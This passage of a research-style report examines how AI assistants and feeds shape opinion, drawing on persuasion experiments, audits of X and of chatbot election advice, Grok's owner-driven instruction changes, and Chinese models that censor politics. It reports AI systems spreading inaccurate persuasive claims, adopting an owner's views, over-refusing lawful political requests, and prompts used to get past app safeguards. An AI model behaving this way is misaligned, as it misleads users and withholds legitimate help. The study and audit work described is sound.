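The persuasive LLMs of 2025 were mostly accurate. Hackenburg's team had an AI fact-checker, whose ratings closely matched those of professionals, rate the claims, and it found 81% of them accurate. But accuracy tended to fall as persuasiveness rose. The most persuasive of the eight approaches the researchers tried was telling the model to rely on facts and evidence. With this approach, 62% of the newer GPT-4o's claims were accurate, compared with 78% under the other approaches. In the 500 conversations that a statistical model predicted would be the most persuasive, opinion moved by 15.9 points and about 30% of the claims were inaccurate, compared with an average of 16% across all conversations.

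The false claims may not be what persuaded people. When the team told one model to make up information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. Rand's explanation is that an LLM pushed to produce more and more facts eventually runs out of true ones. The voter study fits this, since its chatbots became far less persuasive when the researchers stopped them from using facts. In all three countries, the chatbots supporting right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims, although the researchers had told every chatbot to stick to the facts.

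The 2026 experiments had similar results. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of checkable claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness, and the number of accurate claims for 75%. The cause is uncertain because 13 averages are few, and the slowed-down AI differed from the ordinary one in length and speed as well as number of claims. Listeners were also poor judges of accuracy. The share of false claims they heard was almost unrelated to whether they thought their partner had lied (a correlation of 0.05).

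If people can't tell whether a persuasive assistant is accurate, its accuracy depends on whoever builds and runs it. Accuracy is also a limited safeguard because, as Rand points out, an argument made entirely of true claims can mislead by what it leaves out, and a fact-checker checking each line would find no errors.

### Answers that are not arguments

Most curation is less overt than a debate, as when someone searches for a health question and reads only the paragraph at the top of the page. In *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025) simulated this by showing 2,004 people mock search pages on four debated health topics. Some pages had an AI summary that stressed benefits, others had one that stressed harms, and the control pages had none.

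The benefit summaries made people's attitudes 0.25 SD more favourable than those of the control group, and the harm summaries made them 0.27 SD less favourable. An operator who switched from one summary to the other would move the average reader by about half a standard deviation, or from the 50th percentile to roughly the 70th. Seven weeks of X's algorithm moved opinions by 0.12 SD, but this comparison is biased towards the summaries because Xu and colleagues measured attitudes straight after people had read them. The harm summaries also reduced support for policies by 0.23 SD, while the benefit summaries had no significant effect on it.

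The order of items on a search page also matters, though the evidence is thinner. Xu and colleagues cite research in which a sponsored result at the top of the page influenced what shoppers chose. In their own experiment, moving the harm summary from the middle of the page to the top lowered attitudes by a further 0.17 SD. Moving the benefit summary the same way raised them by 0.10 SD, which was not statistically significant. Position mattered less than whether there was a summary at all, and it had no significant effect on policy support.

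Xu's team chose the slant of those summaries. Yale University's *AI's hidden bias* (2026) reports on an experiment that also tested summaries written without a requested slant. Its 1,912 participants read about a 1919 general strike in Seattle and student protests in 1968, either in Wikipedia or in a summary by GPT-4o, a model from 2024. People who read GPT-4o's default summaries expressed somewhat more liberal opinions about the events than people who read Wikipedia. When the researchers asked GPT-4o for a liberal slant, readers of all political views expressed more liberal opinions, but a conservative slant had a significant effect only on conservatives. Wikipedia is not perfectly neutral, so the experiment does not show which of the two sources is biased. The differences were small, and a newer model might produce different ones.

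Smaller studies suggest that slanted answers also affect choices. In *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (Wise, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), 336 people decided how to change US defence spending. Those who talked to a chatbot that framed the question in terms of particular values chose significantly different budgets from those who talked to a neutral one. A University of Washington team gave deliberately biased versions of ChatGPT to 299 Democrats and Republicans. One of the tests used obscure issues such as covenant marriage (GeekWire, *AI chatbots sway political opinions but education could offer protection*). The biased chatbots swayed people's views, often by reframing the topic, according to UW News' *With just a few messages, biased AI chatbots swayed people's political views* (2025). People rarely have firm opinions on subjects they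 have barely heard of, so framing can influence them more on those subjects, which are also the kind people look up.

AI writing assistants can influence the opinions of the people who use them. *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023) reports an early experiment with the GPT-3 generation of models. In it, 1,506 people wrote a post on whether social media is good for society, and some of them had a writing assistant that favoured one side. The assistant's suggestions affected both the opinions in the posts, as rated by independent judges, and the writers' own answers in a survey afterwards. *Reactive Writers* (2026), which studies how people write with AI, offers an explanation. Writers start from the ideas on the screen and decide whether to accept or develop them, instead of searching their memories for something to say. A slant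 introduced this way would also reach people who read the finished text, and they would have no reason to connect it with an AI.

### Talking people out of false beliefs

The same methods can correct errors. In a 2024 study that Hackenburg and colleagues cite, Thomas Costello, Pennycook and Rand used conversations with an AI to reduce people's belief in conspiracy theories, and followed up two months later. That study used older models. In a newer experiment, which Waldron mentions, the AI's arguments also worked when people thought they were talking to a human expert, so people were apparently responding to the arguments rather than to any special authority of machines.

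Costello and another group of co-authors reported in a 2026 preprint that a tool that can argue people out of a conspiracy theory can also argue them into one. So the success of corrective conversations supports giving one operator control of them only if there is some way to make sure the corrections are accurate.

In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, ChatGPT tried to talk people out of misconceptions about economics in three rounds of conversation. It persuaded them less when they perceived it as politically biased. This supports Stratechery's view that a noticeable slant hurts a company. It also means that a government or company known to favour one side might have trouble correcting even plain factual errors among its opponents.

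### From a paid conversation to a whole population

In these experiments, the researchers chose the topic and the assistant, and paid people to take part. In ordinary use, people choose the assistant, ask it mostly about work, recipes or homework, and can stop at any time. Rand describes getting people to engage with a political chatbot at all as "a high bar to clear". Hackenburg's team likewise says in both of its studies that long conversations full of information are the most persuasive kind, and probably the hardest to get unpaid people to have.

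Laboratory experiments could also understate the effect. Participants in the voter study knew that the chatbot would try to persuade them, while someone who asks an assistant what a new law does expects an explanation and may be less on guard. That person may also use the same assistant every day for years.

A rough calculation shows how much these differences matter:

shift in average opinion = effect × share exposed × share attentive × share of the effect left after a month

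The effect in the first row of the table is the 9.4-point average from the 2025 experiments, and 39% is the midpoint of the range for the share of the effect that remained after a month. The other two shares are assumptions. "Exposed" means that a person receives a slanted answer on the issue, and "attentive" means that the person follows it as closely as a paid participant would.

| Situation | Effect (points) | Exposed | Attentive | Left after a month | Shift in average opinion (points) |
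|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People may discuss the issue with an assistant if they like | 9.4 | 20% | 25% | 39% | 0.18 |
| A short AI summary appears above search results | 7 | 60% | 30% | 39% (assumed) | 0.49 |
| One assistant has replaced most other sources | 9.4 | 90% | 50% | 39% | 1.65 |

In the first row, an effect of more than 9 points shrinks to less than a fifth of a point. The summary is less persuasive than the conversation but has a larger overall effect, because people see it without having decided to talk about politics. Even in the third row, the average moves by less than 2 points on a 100-point scale of agreement, far too little to decide what most people believe. These points are not percentages of the vote. If one person in 25 changes their voting intention, as in the American experiment, and those changes fade at the same rate as the changes in opinion there, the first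 row's shares would leave about 7 changed intentions per 10,000 voters.

All of these figures assume one conversation on one issue, and the effect of many conversations is the least certain part of the calculation. The 2026 follow-up found that about a seventh of the effect remained. If the effect had shrunk by 61% every month, almost none would have been left after ten months, so a small part seems to fade much more slowly than the rest. Ten conversations that each left 1.9 points behind would produce a lasting shift of 19 points if their effects added up, but only 1.9 points if the later ones repeated what the first had already achieved. Hackenburg and colleagues list this as a question for future research, and for a curator whose users return every day, it matters more than the size of any single effect.

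Competition between assistants also changes the result. If 60% of people used an assistant that leaned one way and 40% used one that leaned equally far the other way, average opinion would move only a fifth as far as if everyone used the first one. The assistants would also push their users apart, so the small change in the average could hide growing disagreement.

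## Audits of feeds and assistants in use

In the persuasion experiments, researchers gave an AI system a slant and measured its effect on people. Those experiments don't show whether the systems people use every day have a slant, and the companies that run these systems seldom publish enough to settle the question. Researchers and journalists therefore carry out audits, which test a deployed system from outside by recording what it shows or answers.

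### How an outside audit works

Some auditors of feeds recruit real users. *Lower Quantity, Higher Quality* (2024) describes a browser extension that saved each tweet as it appeared on a participant's screen, along with any links in it and whether the participant liked, commented on or retweeted it. The extension could also force Twitter to show either the chronological or the algorithmic feed.

Other auditors create test accounts, often called sock puppets. *Echo Chambers in the Age of Algorithms* (2024) used 20 Twitter accounts, set up in matched pairs around five US Senate races. Both accounts in a pair began by following the same candidate but used different methods to add more accounts to follow, so any later difference between them probably came from those methods.

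A real user's feed depends on both the software and the user's past behaviour, so it is hard to tell which one caused a slant. *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (2025) describes this difficulty as a common criticism of automated audits. A new test account has no past behaviour, but the software still chooses what to show it based on data from other users.

Researchers audit assistants by asking them questions. ISD's *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026) asked the default consumer models of six developers 15 ordinary voter questions, plus five questions per state about disputed claims, and checked whether the answers got worse in Spanish. Auditors also have to repeat their questions, because an assistant rarely gives the same answer twice. If an assistant recommended a candidate in one answer out of 300, an auditor who asked 200 times would have about an even chance of missing it.

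Even a careful audit seldom reveals the cause of its result, because different causes can produce the same feed. If a feed shows more posts from one party, the reason could be the weights in the scoring formula, a model trained on users' reactions, a larger supply of posts from that party, or an engineer who wanted that outcome.

### The values that X's feed favours

*Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) examines whether X's For You feed favours posts that express its users' values. In September and October 2024, 715 American users installed an extension that collected their For You feed and the posts from accounts they followed. They also reported their own values on a standard psychological scale that covers 19 values, including caring, tradition and the security of society. An LLM scored the posts for the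 same values, so the researchers could see which posts from followed accounts For You tended to pick and which values those posts expressed.

The feed favoured posts about tradition, following rules and a secure society. It demoted posts about caring, being dependable and protecting nature.

Epstein and colleagues used a rank correlation to compare the values the feed favours with those its users hold. The correlation is 1 if two lists put the values in the same order, −1 if one list reverses the other, and around 0 if they are unrelated. Suppose a user ranks four values in the order caring, independence, tradition, wealth, and the feed favours them in the order independence, tradition, wealth, caring. The correlation is −0.2, because her top value comes last in the feed's order, even though the other three are in the same order in both lists.

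| Correlation with users' own values | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Posts by the accounts they follow | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Posts the feed favoured | −0.23 | −0.04 |
| Posts the feed favoured (repeat study) | −0.20 | 0.04 |
| What users thought the feed favoured | 0.03 | 0.16 |
| Posts they liked | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Posts they reposted | 0.41 | 0.28 |
| Posts they replied to | −0.07 | 0.06 |

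People mostly followed accounts that shared their values, but X's software tended to choose posts from those accounts that were a worse fit for their values. The mismatch was small on average (−0.15) but much clearer for Democrats, and users of both parties underestimated it. The study covers only posts from followed accounts, so it does not show whether posts X recommends from accounts people don't follow fit their values better or worse.

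Epstein and colleagues suspect that replies are the reason. People like and repost what they agree with, but they also reply to argue, and X's formula has long given a reply far more weight than a like. A Democrat who argues with a post she dislikes may therefore receive more posts of that kind, and argue with those too. Stanford HAI's article *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) overstates the finding when it reports that users engage more with content they disagree with. The table shows more likes and reposts for content users agree with, and replies made up only 6.8% of reactions. If that share also holds for the 961 reactions to posts that had value labels, the finding about replies is based on about 65 replies.

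The gap between the parties could also arise without such a loop. Republicans tend to rank tradition and conformity higher than Democrats do, so a feed that favoured those values equally for everyone would still suit Republicans better. Epstein and colleagues write that future work must test their explanation causally, and Epstein told 404 Media that he did not want to speculate about why Democrats fared worse (*X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds*, 2026).

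An earlier audit, *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, makes the general finding more believable because it asked users directly and did not depend on a scale of values. Users slightly preferred the tweets that Twitter's algorithm chose to those in the chronological feed, but among political tweets they liked the algorithm's choices less. Twitter's internal tests had nevertheless found that the algorithm kept people on the platform longer.

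X did not answer 404 Media's request for comment, but Nikita Bier wrote that the feed no longer favours replies in this way. He also claimed that his boost for friends' posts had cut ragebait by an order of magnitude, but no outside measurement confirms this. He may well be right that the feed has changed, since the data were nearly two years old when the study came out. An audit this thorough takes so long that the company can replace the system before the results come out.

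### Musk's account and the question of ownership

Graham and Andrejevic, two Australian media researchers, looked for signs that X's owner, Elon Musk, had tilted its feed to the right. They compared engagement with Musk's account to engagement with other prominent users, and then compared Republican-leaning with Democratic-leaning accounts. In mid-July 2024, views of Musk's posts more than doubled and reposts more than tripled. Musk had endorsed Donald Trump on 13 July, shortly after a gunman tried to kill Trump at a rally.

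According to the abstract, which appears in Pixel Envy's *Potential Algorithmic Bias on X During the 2024 U.S. Election*, the timing suggests that X changed something on its platform. But the attack would have drawn people to political posts even if X had changed nothing, and the endorsement gave them a new reason to read Musk's posts. The jump also affected every account in the comparison. Tech Policy Press' *New Research Points to Possible Algorithmic Bias on X* rightly treats the findings as preliminary. The headline of heise online's *X/Twitter apparently moved to the right on an identifiable date* goes beyond what engagement figures can show.

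Proof of intent would have to come from inside the company, for example from its log of code changes. Insiders have supplied something like it once, in February 2023, when the newsletter Platformer, relying on sources at the company, reported that engineers had raised the ranking of Musk's posts by a factor of 1,000 after one of his posts drew fewer views than one by Joe Biden.

Twitter's feed already leaned right before Musk bought the company. In a study published in 2022, months before the purchase, Twitter researchers and outside academics kept some of a group of about two million users on a chronological feed and compared it with the algorithmic one. *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* reports that the algorithm amplified right-leaning politicians and news sources more than left-leaning ones, but found no evidence that it amplified extreme groups. The mainstream right had the advantage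 in six of the seven countries studied, according to *Effects of Algorithmic Trend Promotion* (2023). Twitter's managers at the time were often accused of favouring the left, so they probably did not intend this result.

The feed's rightward lean persisted under Musk. *Auditing Political Exposure Bias* used 120 test accounts to study X for six weeks during the 2024 campaign. Accounts on both sides saw more of what matched their politics, and new accounts had feeds that leaned right by default. A ranking system that learns from reactions might produce this lean under any owner. Musk may have added to it, but showing that would require comparing the size of the lean before and after he took over, using the same method.

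### Two models, nearly 500 races

Before the US midterm elections of November 2026, the design studio Convovo asked two models whom to vote for in nearly 500 races for Congress and governor. Its leader, the Cornell professor Tapan Parikh, told each model to name one candidate and not to hedge. According to IBTimes UK's *Grok Picks Republicans in 92% of US Election Races*, Grok 4.7, from Musk's AI company, picked Republicans 92% of the time. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol picked Democrats 97% of the time.

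Antipov (2026) points out in *Grok за республиканцев, GPT за демократов* that these percentages count only answers that named a candidate from one of the two main parties. The two models agreed in fewer than 10% of races, but that adds little to the other two figures, because with percentages this lopsided, agreement would have to fall between 5% and 11% if both models had picked a major-party candidate in every race.

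Convovo accessed the models through their application programming interfaces (APIs), which developers use to build a model into their own products. A company can give its consumer app extra instructions and filters that its API lacks. When Parikh's team asked the consumer versions of ChatGPT and Grok the same question, both declined to choose. OpenAI objected that the test therefore did not reflect what ChatGPT users experience. Parikh answered that simple prompts could get past the apps' safeguards and produced largely the same picks.

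OpenAI's objection is a good one if the question is how many voters have received such advice from ChatGPT, but it doesn't cover other companies' products. A start-up that built a voting guide on the API could pass the model's lean on to its users without knowing it.

GPT searched more often for candidates' positions on healthcare and abortion, while Grok searched more often for their positions on immigration, taxes, crime and energy. GPT sometimes searched for the Democrat but not the Republican. Grok cited posts on X in 41% of its answers, a Christian conservative voter guide in 39% and the website of the conservative group Turning Point Action in 23%. It also cited non-partisan sites such as Ballotpedia. GPT often relied on Wikipedia, Reddit, and the news outlets Associated Press and Axios.

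At the request of the news site TechCrunch, Parikh repeated 30 races with web search switched off. GPT still chose 24 Democrats and one Republican, and declined to choose in five races. Grok declined in 27 and chose Democrats in the other three. Parikh concluded that GPT's preference is in its trained parameters, while Grok's comes from its searches.

The evidence of a preference is fairly strong for GPT, which still showed one without web access. It is weaker for Grok, because it comes from only thirty races and the team had also changed the question by supplying the candidates' names. A model that refuses to answer may still have a preference. Antipov adds that each API request to Grok included about 1,240 tokens, or roughly 900 words, that the researchers could neither read nor change. These may be instructions from the company, but nobody outside it knows what they contain.

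Research on Japan also suggests that a model's sources affect its answers. In a study that Stanford APARC describes, Hall and Miyazaki found that AI models drew on the website of *Akahata*, the Japanese Communist Party's newspaper, and classified it as news media. Letting a model search X made its recommendations more left-wing in Japan, the opposite of what the researchers had expected from American debates. A search tool can therefore shift answers in different political directions in different countries, even if its owner has the same politics everywhere.

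Grok looked like a Republican model in some tests that year, but not in all of them. The Washington Post asked six models political questions and sorted the answers by which side's arguments they contained, according to The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions*.

| Model | Answers with only left-leaning arguments |
|---|---|
| OpenAI GPT-5.5 | 80% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 70% |
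| Gab Arya | 50% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 43% |
| Grok 4.3 | 40% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7% |

Grok gave more right-leaning answers than the other models did, but it still gave left-leaning answers more often than right-leaning ones. The change from Grok 4.3 to 4.7 may explain part of the difference from Convovo's result. The type of question may also explain part of it, since a question about the death penalty does not lead a model to a Christian voter guide.

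Arya is the most surprising entry. The right-wing platform Gab says it built the model on Christian values and conservative principles, but Arya often didn't give conservative answers. The Decoder suggests that Grok, at least, leans left because it was trained on the same data as its rivals or on their output. Even an owner who can give a model any instructions may find it hard to change what it learned in training.

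### ChatGPT before and after the vote

API tests leave out the information ChatGPT has stored about the user. Princeton researchers therefore audited ChatGPT in people's own accounts (*After the election, ChatGPT will (sometimes) tell you who you should have*, CITP Blog, 2026). They recruited users in five states with close Senate races, 160 before the midterms and 167 about a week after. A browser extension sent each question four times from every account, twice with ChatGPT's memory of past conversations switched on and twice with it off. The researchers compared the two answers from each setting to measure how much ChatGPT's answers varied by chance.

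Before the vote, participants told ChatGPT an issue they cared about and asked whom to vote for. It named a candidate in 2 of 576 answers. When they asked after the vote whom they should have voted for, it named a candidate in 34 of 616 answers, usually a Democrat. Whether memory was on or off made no difference, with 17 of the 34 answers coming from each setting.

ChatGPT's sources also changed. Before the vote, 78% of its answers about voting choices cited Democracy Works, a non-profit that compiles official voting information and that OpenAI had connected to ChatGPT for the election, but a week after the vote none did. Losing that source may have made ChatGPT more likely to pick a candidate, or OpenAI may have had a rule that applied only to upcoming elections. The researchers also put the question in the past tense after the vote, so they can't tell whether the tense or the date affected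 the answers. Asking about a past election in the present tense, or about a future one in the past tense, might help separate the two.

Memory had a small effect on slant. Answers with and without memory differed by 0.16 SD more than two answers under the same setting did. Answers with memory leaned 0.08 SD towards the user's own party, compared with 0.10 SD before the election, and the later figure could be due to chance. Two LLMs, one from Anthropic and one from OpenAI, rated the slant of each answer. If these models have a political lean, their neutral point could be off. This matters less for comparisons between answers, since the same models rated all of them.

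Users can also get a recommendation by telling an assistant their goal. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes a liberal Democrat who hoped to stop the Republican Spencer Pratt in the Los Angeles mayoral primary and asked Claude for strategic options. Claude advised her to vote for the incumbent, Karen Bass, over another candidate, Nithya Raman. This differs from choosing a party for someone who has expressed no preference, because she set the goal and Claude advised only on tactics.

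Few people so far ask chatbots for election information or voting advice. IBTimes UK cites a Pew survey in which 8% of American adults had used chatbots for election information, and 40% of those, or about 3% of all adults, wanted help deciding how to vote.

### Changes to Grok's instructions

Most audits can't identify a cause, but several changes to Grok in 2025 left unusually clear evidence. Grok replies publicly to users on X, so thousands of people could see and compare its answers.

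On 14 May 2025 Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa when people asked about unrelated things such as baseball. Musk had often posted about the subject. Grok's developer, then called xAI, said that someone, whom it did not name, had made an unauthorised change to Grok's instructions early that morning, directing it to give a specific response on a political topic. The company promised to publish the instructions from then on and to have staff monitor Grok's answers around the clock.

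In July 2025 Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". Its developer, xAI, had recently instructed it not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if they were well supported. xAI apologised and blamed an update to the code around the model, which was live for 16 hours and made Grok imitate users' posts, including extremist ones. The Decoder instead blames xAI for deliberately neglecting safety guidelines while users provoked the chatbot. Both explanations could be true, since a chatbot that imitates users can repeat extremist posts if its safety limits are too weak to prevent it.

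Musk also intervened openly that month. When Grok told a user that misinformation was the biggest threat to Western civilisation, he called the answer idiotic and promised to fix it. By the next day, Grok was naming low birth rates instead, the New York Times later reported.

Grok could also follow its owner's views without being instructed to. The programmer Simon Willison asked Grok 4 which side it supported in the Israeli-Palestinian conflict, and watched it search X for Musk's posts on the subject before it answered. He found nothing in its instructions that told it to do this. xAI explained that when someone asked Grok for its opinion, it reasoned that it had none and looked up what xAI or Musk had said, to align itself with the company. xAI then changed the instructions to stop this. A company's stated policy is therefore incomplete evidence of whose views an assistant repeats, because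 the model may adopt its owner's views without being told to.

By 2026 the evidence was less direct. In the Washington Post's test, Grok 4.3 took an exclusively right-leaning position on trans rights, matching Musk's own. The Decoder infers that someone intervened on that topic, but Grok might also have found Musk's posts by itself, as it did when Willison asked about Israel.

### How accurately assistants report the news

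Slant and accuracy are separate properties of an answer. In a large test of news accuracy that the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC published in October 2025, journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries judged about 3,000 answers from ChatGPT, Microsoft's Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. They found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers, and major errors of fact, including outdated or invented details, in 20%. The most common problem was poor sourcing, such as a claim that the cited article did not support.

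These assistants have been updated many times since, but the problem seems to remain. The Next Web's *ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok are not ready to brief American voters* (2026) reports that a May 2026 study still found all four unreliable on news, including election news. States United Democracy Center's *AI and Elections* tested ChatGPT and Google's AI on questions about how to vote in six states and found their answers incomplete and inconsistent, though accuracy was improving.

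The Next Web also cites a NewsGuard test in which ten leading chatbots repeated false claims in 35% of their responses in August 2025, up from 18% a year earlier. Part of the rise came from the chatbots answering every question in 2025, after declining to answer 31% of them in 2024. Among the questions they answered, the share with a false claim rose from about 26% to 35%. NewsGuard asks only about falsehoods that are already circulating, so the 35% figure can't be applied to ordinary questions about the news.

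For a society's shared understanding, it matters whether different assistants make the same mistakes. Suppose four assistants each get a fifth of news questions wrong. If their errors are unrelated, all four will be wrong on about one question in 600, and a reader who compares their answers will usually see a disagreement when any of them is wrong. If they all rely on the same faulty source, they could be wrong together on a fifth of questions, and comparing them would only make the reader more confident in the wrong answer. Published accuracy tests usually give an error rate for each assistant but not how often the errors coincide.

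### What outsiders notice

The Grok episodes show that an operator can change, within a day, what an assistant tells millions of people. Outsiders caught those changes quickly, largely because the results were so strange. For example, Grok brought up South Africa in a conversation about baseball. If the same instruction had applied only to questions about South Africa, users would have had far less reason to suspect it. Nobody knows what share of such changes outsiders catch, because the ones they miss go uncounted.

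Omissions are even harder to catch, because an auditor must already know about an event to check whether an assistant omits it. In a country with several independent newsrooms and competing assistants, someone will probably know about the event and ask. Grok and GPT made opposite picks in the election test, which is good evidence that no central curator controls American assistants today. But competition between assistants offers less protection than that test suggests. On the Washington Post's policy questions, the models of five competing companies, including one that set out to be conservative, gave only the left's arguments in at least 40% of their answers.

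## What state censorship shows about central control

Auditors can catch an omission by an American AI assistant because someone else has usually reported the missing fact. The Chinese government has worked for decades to prevent such reporting. It punishes domestic media for publishing what it considers threatening, blocks many foreign websites, and makes internet companies delete some of what their users write. Researchers have measured this system more closely than any other attempt at central curation, so it is the best test of whether a central curator can change beliefs and still work when people try to evade it.

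### What the censors delete

Chinese censorship of social media works in three layers. The Great Firewall blocks foreign sites such as Facebook, keyword filters stop people from posting banned words, and human censors read what gets through and delete some of it. King, Pan and Roberts measured these deletions in *How Censorship in China Allows Government Criticism but Silences Collective Expression* (2013). In the first half of 2011, their software copied posts from 1,382 Chinese sites before the censors reached them, then checked repeatedly to see which had disappeared. They collected 3.67 million posts on 85 topics, from the dissident artist Ai Weiwei to a popular video game. The censors removed about 13% of posts, mostly within a day.

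The researchers found 87 bursts of discussion and traced each one to an event. They then compared the share of posts deleted during each burst with the share deleted on the same topic at other times. The share rose by 27 percentage points on average when the event was a protest or something else that might bring people together. It fell by 1 point for government policies and by 4 for other news. During the protests, censors deleted posts that supported the government as well as posts that attacked it. They were no more likely to delete scathing criticism of leaders and policies than other posts. One of the most heavily censored subjects was a false rumour that iodised salt protects against radiation, which had sent crowds to the shops after the Fukushima nuclear accident.

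The censors seem to have cared more about whether people could act together than about what they thought. A government can survive much private anger if people don't know how many others are angry. Keeping people from knowing this is a smaller task than controlling what they believe.

*Dilemma of Criticism* contrasts this account with research by Tai, who argues that the Communist Party tends to ban news that directly threatens its legitimacy. Both could be true if the party holds news organisations to a stricter standard than people who complain online.

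### Inconvenience and distraction

Margaret Roberts, one of the three researchers, later argued that censorship can work through friction. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) summarises the idea as making information harder to obtain, which deters many people even if determined ones still get it. If a foreign page loads slowly, for example, most readers will give up, and they may blame the connection. A low rank in a feed has much the same effect.

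Distraction works by adding material. In a 2017 study based on leaked emails from a district propaganda office, King, Pan and Roberts estimated that Chinese government workers write about 448 million social media posts a year posing as ordinary users. Most of the posts cheered for China or changed the subject, and very few argued with critics. An LLM could write posts like these for almost nothing. It could also argue with every critic, but that might be a mistake, because arguing draws attention to the subject the government wants people to forget.

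### Giving students an uncensored internet

If censorship works mainly by blocking access, removing the block should change what people read. *The Impact of Media Censorship* (Chen and Yang, 2018) tested this with 1,800 university students in Beijing. A Stanford summary of the version published in 2019, SCCEI's *Does Bypassing Internet Censorship in China Change Individual Beliefs, Attitudes, and Behaviors?*, dates the experiment to 2015–2017 and puts the number of students at 1,400.

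Researchers gave randomly chosen students free tools for getting past the Great Firewall for 18 months. Nearly half never used them, and almost none of the rest spent time on blocked foreign news sites. For four months, some students also received small incentives to visit those sites. Their time on foreign news rose by 435% on average and stayed high after the incentives ended. About 23% of these newly exposed students later paid to keep their access.

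This suggests that fear was not the main reason students had ignored foreign news, because the incentives did not reduce the risk of punishment. Chen and Yang think the students had underestimated the value of the sites. People who have never read a newspaper have little basis for judging its value.

Reading foreign news did change beliefs. Students with both access and incentives learned more about censored events, became more pessimistic about China's economy, trusted the government less and were more likely to plan to leave the country. When the researchers ranked students on all their measures together, the median student in this group moved from the 47th percentile to the 55th. If the scores follow a bell curve, that is about 0.2 standard deviations, a larger shift than X's algorithm produced in seven weeks. It does not measure the whole effect of censorship, because the students had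 grown up with censorship and still lived among people who read only domestic media.

What the students learned did not spread far. If one student read about a censored event on a foreign site, her roommate was 12.7 percentage points more likely to answer a quiz question about it correctly. Suppose everyone who learns of an event talks to three people who have not heard of it, and each of them has a 12.7% chance of learning of it. Each informed person then informs 0.38 others on average. The news soon stops spreading, with about 1.6 people informed for every one who read it at its source. For the news to keep spreading, each informed person would need to talk to at least eight people who had not heard it. Chen and Yang could observe only roommates, so the true rate of spread may be higher.

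The study's simulation, calibrated to the experiment, gives a similar result. Censorship would survive even if the government let many more students through the firewall, as long as nobody encouraged them to read foreign news. If every student received both access and incentives, the whole student population would eventually learn the censored facts. An imperfect barrier can therefore hide a fact from most people, but only if most of them don't go looking for it. In the experiment, a few months of incentives were enough to get students to look.

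### What AI adds to the censor's tools

King and colleagues report that individual websites employed up to 1,000 censors each, and that the state had 20,000 to 50,000 internet police and monitors, as well as an estimated 250,000 to 300,000 people who posted on its behalf. Employing 20,000 of the police and monitors at an assumed 10,000 dollars each per year would cost 200 million dollars a year. A small LLM could read 100 million posts a day, with a page or two of instructions attached to each, for about 4 million dollars a year at the prices assumed earlier.

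In 2013 King and colleagues thought censors almost certainly made the final decisions by hand, because no known software came near their accuracy. People could get around keyword filters with homophones, such as writing the Chinese for "river crab" instead of the similar-sounding "harmonious", the government's word for the society it wanted, but human censors understood the substitution. An LLM can often work out the intended meaning from the surrounding text, and many current models can also read the words in a screenshot, which a keyword filter can't.

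Liu and colleagues tested whether Chinese models can tell criticism from organising, as the human censors did. They asked four models to classify political requests by how much each could help people act together. Three of the models answered every question, and they recognised 95.2% of the purely critical requests as not mobilising anyone. The requests were short and clearly written, so the models might do worse on slang, irony or an unfamiliar joke.

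The Chinese government is already pushing companies to improve their automated censorship. *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (Pan and Xu, 2026) quotes the internet regulator's report on an enforcement campaign that ran from April to July 2025. According to the regulator, companies including 360 improved their "semantic recognition models" to block politically sensitive and pornographic content more accurately. The quoted passage gives no error rates.

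### Assistants that refuse or reshape political answers

Assistants let the state act before anyone has published anything. Since August 2023, Chinese rules have required generative AI services to uphold "core socialist values". Services that could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and register before launch. According to CEIAS's *Chinese LLMs and the Spillover Effects of Political Alignment*, 611 services had registered by November 2025.

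Pan and Xu asked four Chinese models and five American ones 145 questions about Chinese politics, repeating each question in 100 separate conversations. When they asked in Chinese, BaiChuan refused 60% of the time, DeepSeek about 36%, Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. None of the American models refused more than 2.8% of the time. DeepSeek also gave completely inaccurate answers in about 22% of cases, compared with 6% to 10% for the American models. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist known for his work on nuclear weapons technology.

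The gap between the two groups was much smaller on 30 less sensitive topics, which counts against the explanation that Chinese companies simply build more cautious or less capable models. ChatGLM, the Chinese model that refused least, was also the only one released before the 2023 rules took effect. Pan and Xu warn that their study cannot prove that the rules caused the refusals. Another limitation is that all the models except DeepSeek and GPT-4o date from 2023.

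Liu and colleagues ran a more precise test on newer models, including Qwen3.8 Max and Kimi K2.6. They wrote requests for help with lawful, peaceful political activity and changed only the place names and the word for the government. When the requests were in English, the four Chinese models refused 86.1% of those set in China, 24.0% of those set in a foreign democracy and 28.5% of those set in an invented place. Kimi, for example, gave detailed advice on organising a petition in a Canadian city but would not help with the same petition in a Chinese one. American models refused 22.9% of the requests set in China and none of those set in the foreign democracy.

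The next table shows how often the Chinese models refused each kind of request, averaged over all three settings.

| Request | Expresses an opinion | Organises other people |
|---|---|---|
| Supports the government | 23.6% | 53.7% |
| Criticises the government | 41.7% | 65.7% |

The models' refusals resemble the deletions of 2011, since organising people raised refusals more than criticising the government did, even when the aim was to support the government. But the models also refused a large share of plain criticism, which the human censors had often allowed. Liu and colleagues suggest that companies refuse too much because they are penalised more for letting something through than for blocking it. Alternatively, the models may reflect a stricter policy than that of 2011. Chen and Yang list corruption and health and safety among the most heavily censored topics of 2016.

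Some censorship is harder to see than a refusal. In Chinese, 23% of the models' answers to political requests avoided the task without refusing outright, for instance by sending the user to official channels, compared with 2% in English. Other answers present the government's view as fact. *DeepSeek for healthcare* reports that when DeepSeek-v3.2-Exp was asked whether China's zero-Covid policy had violated civil liberties, it called the policy a "scientifically based and timely strategy".

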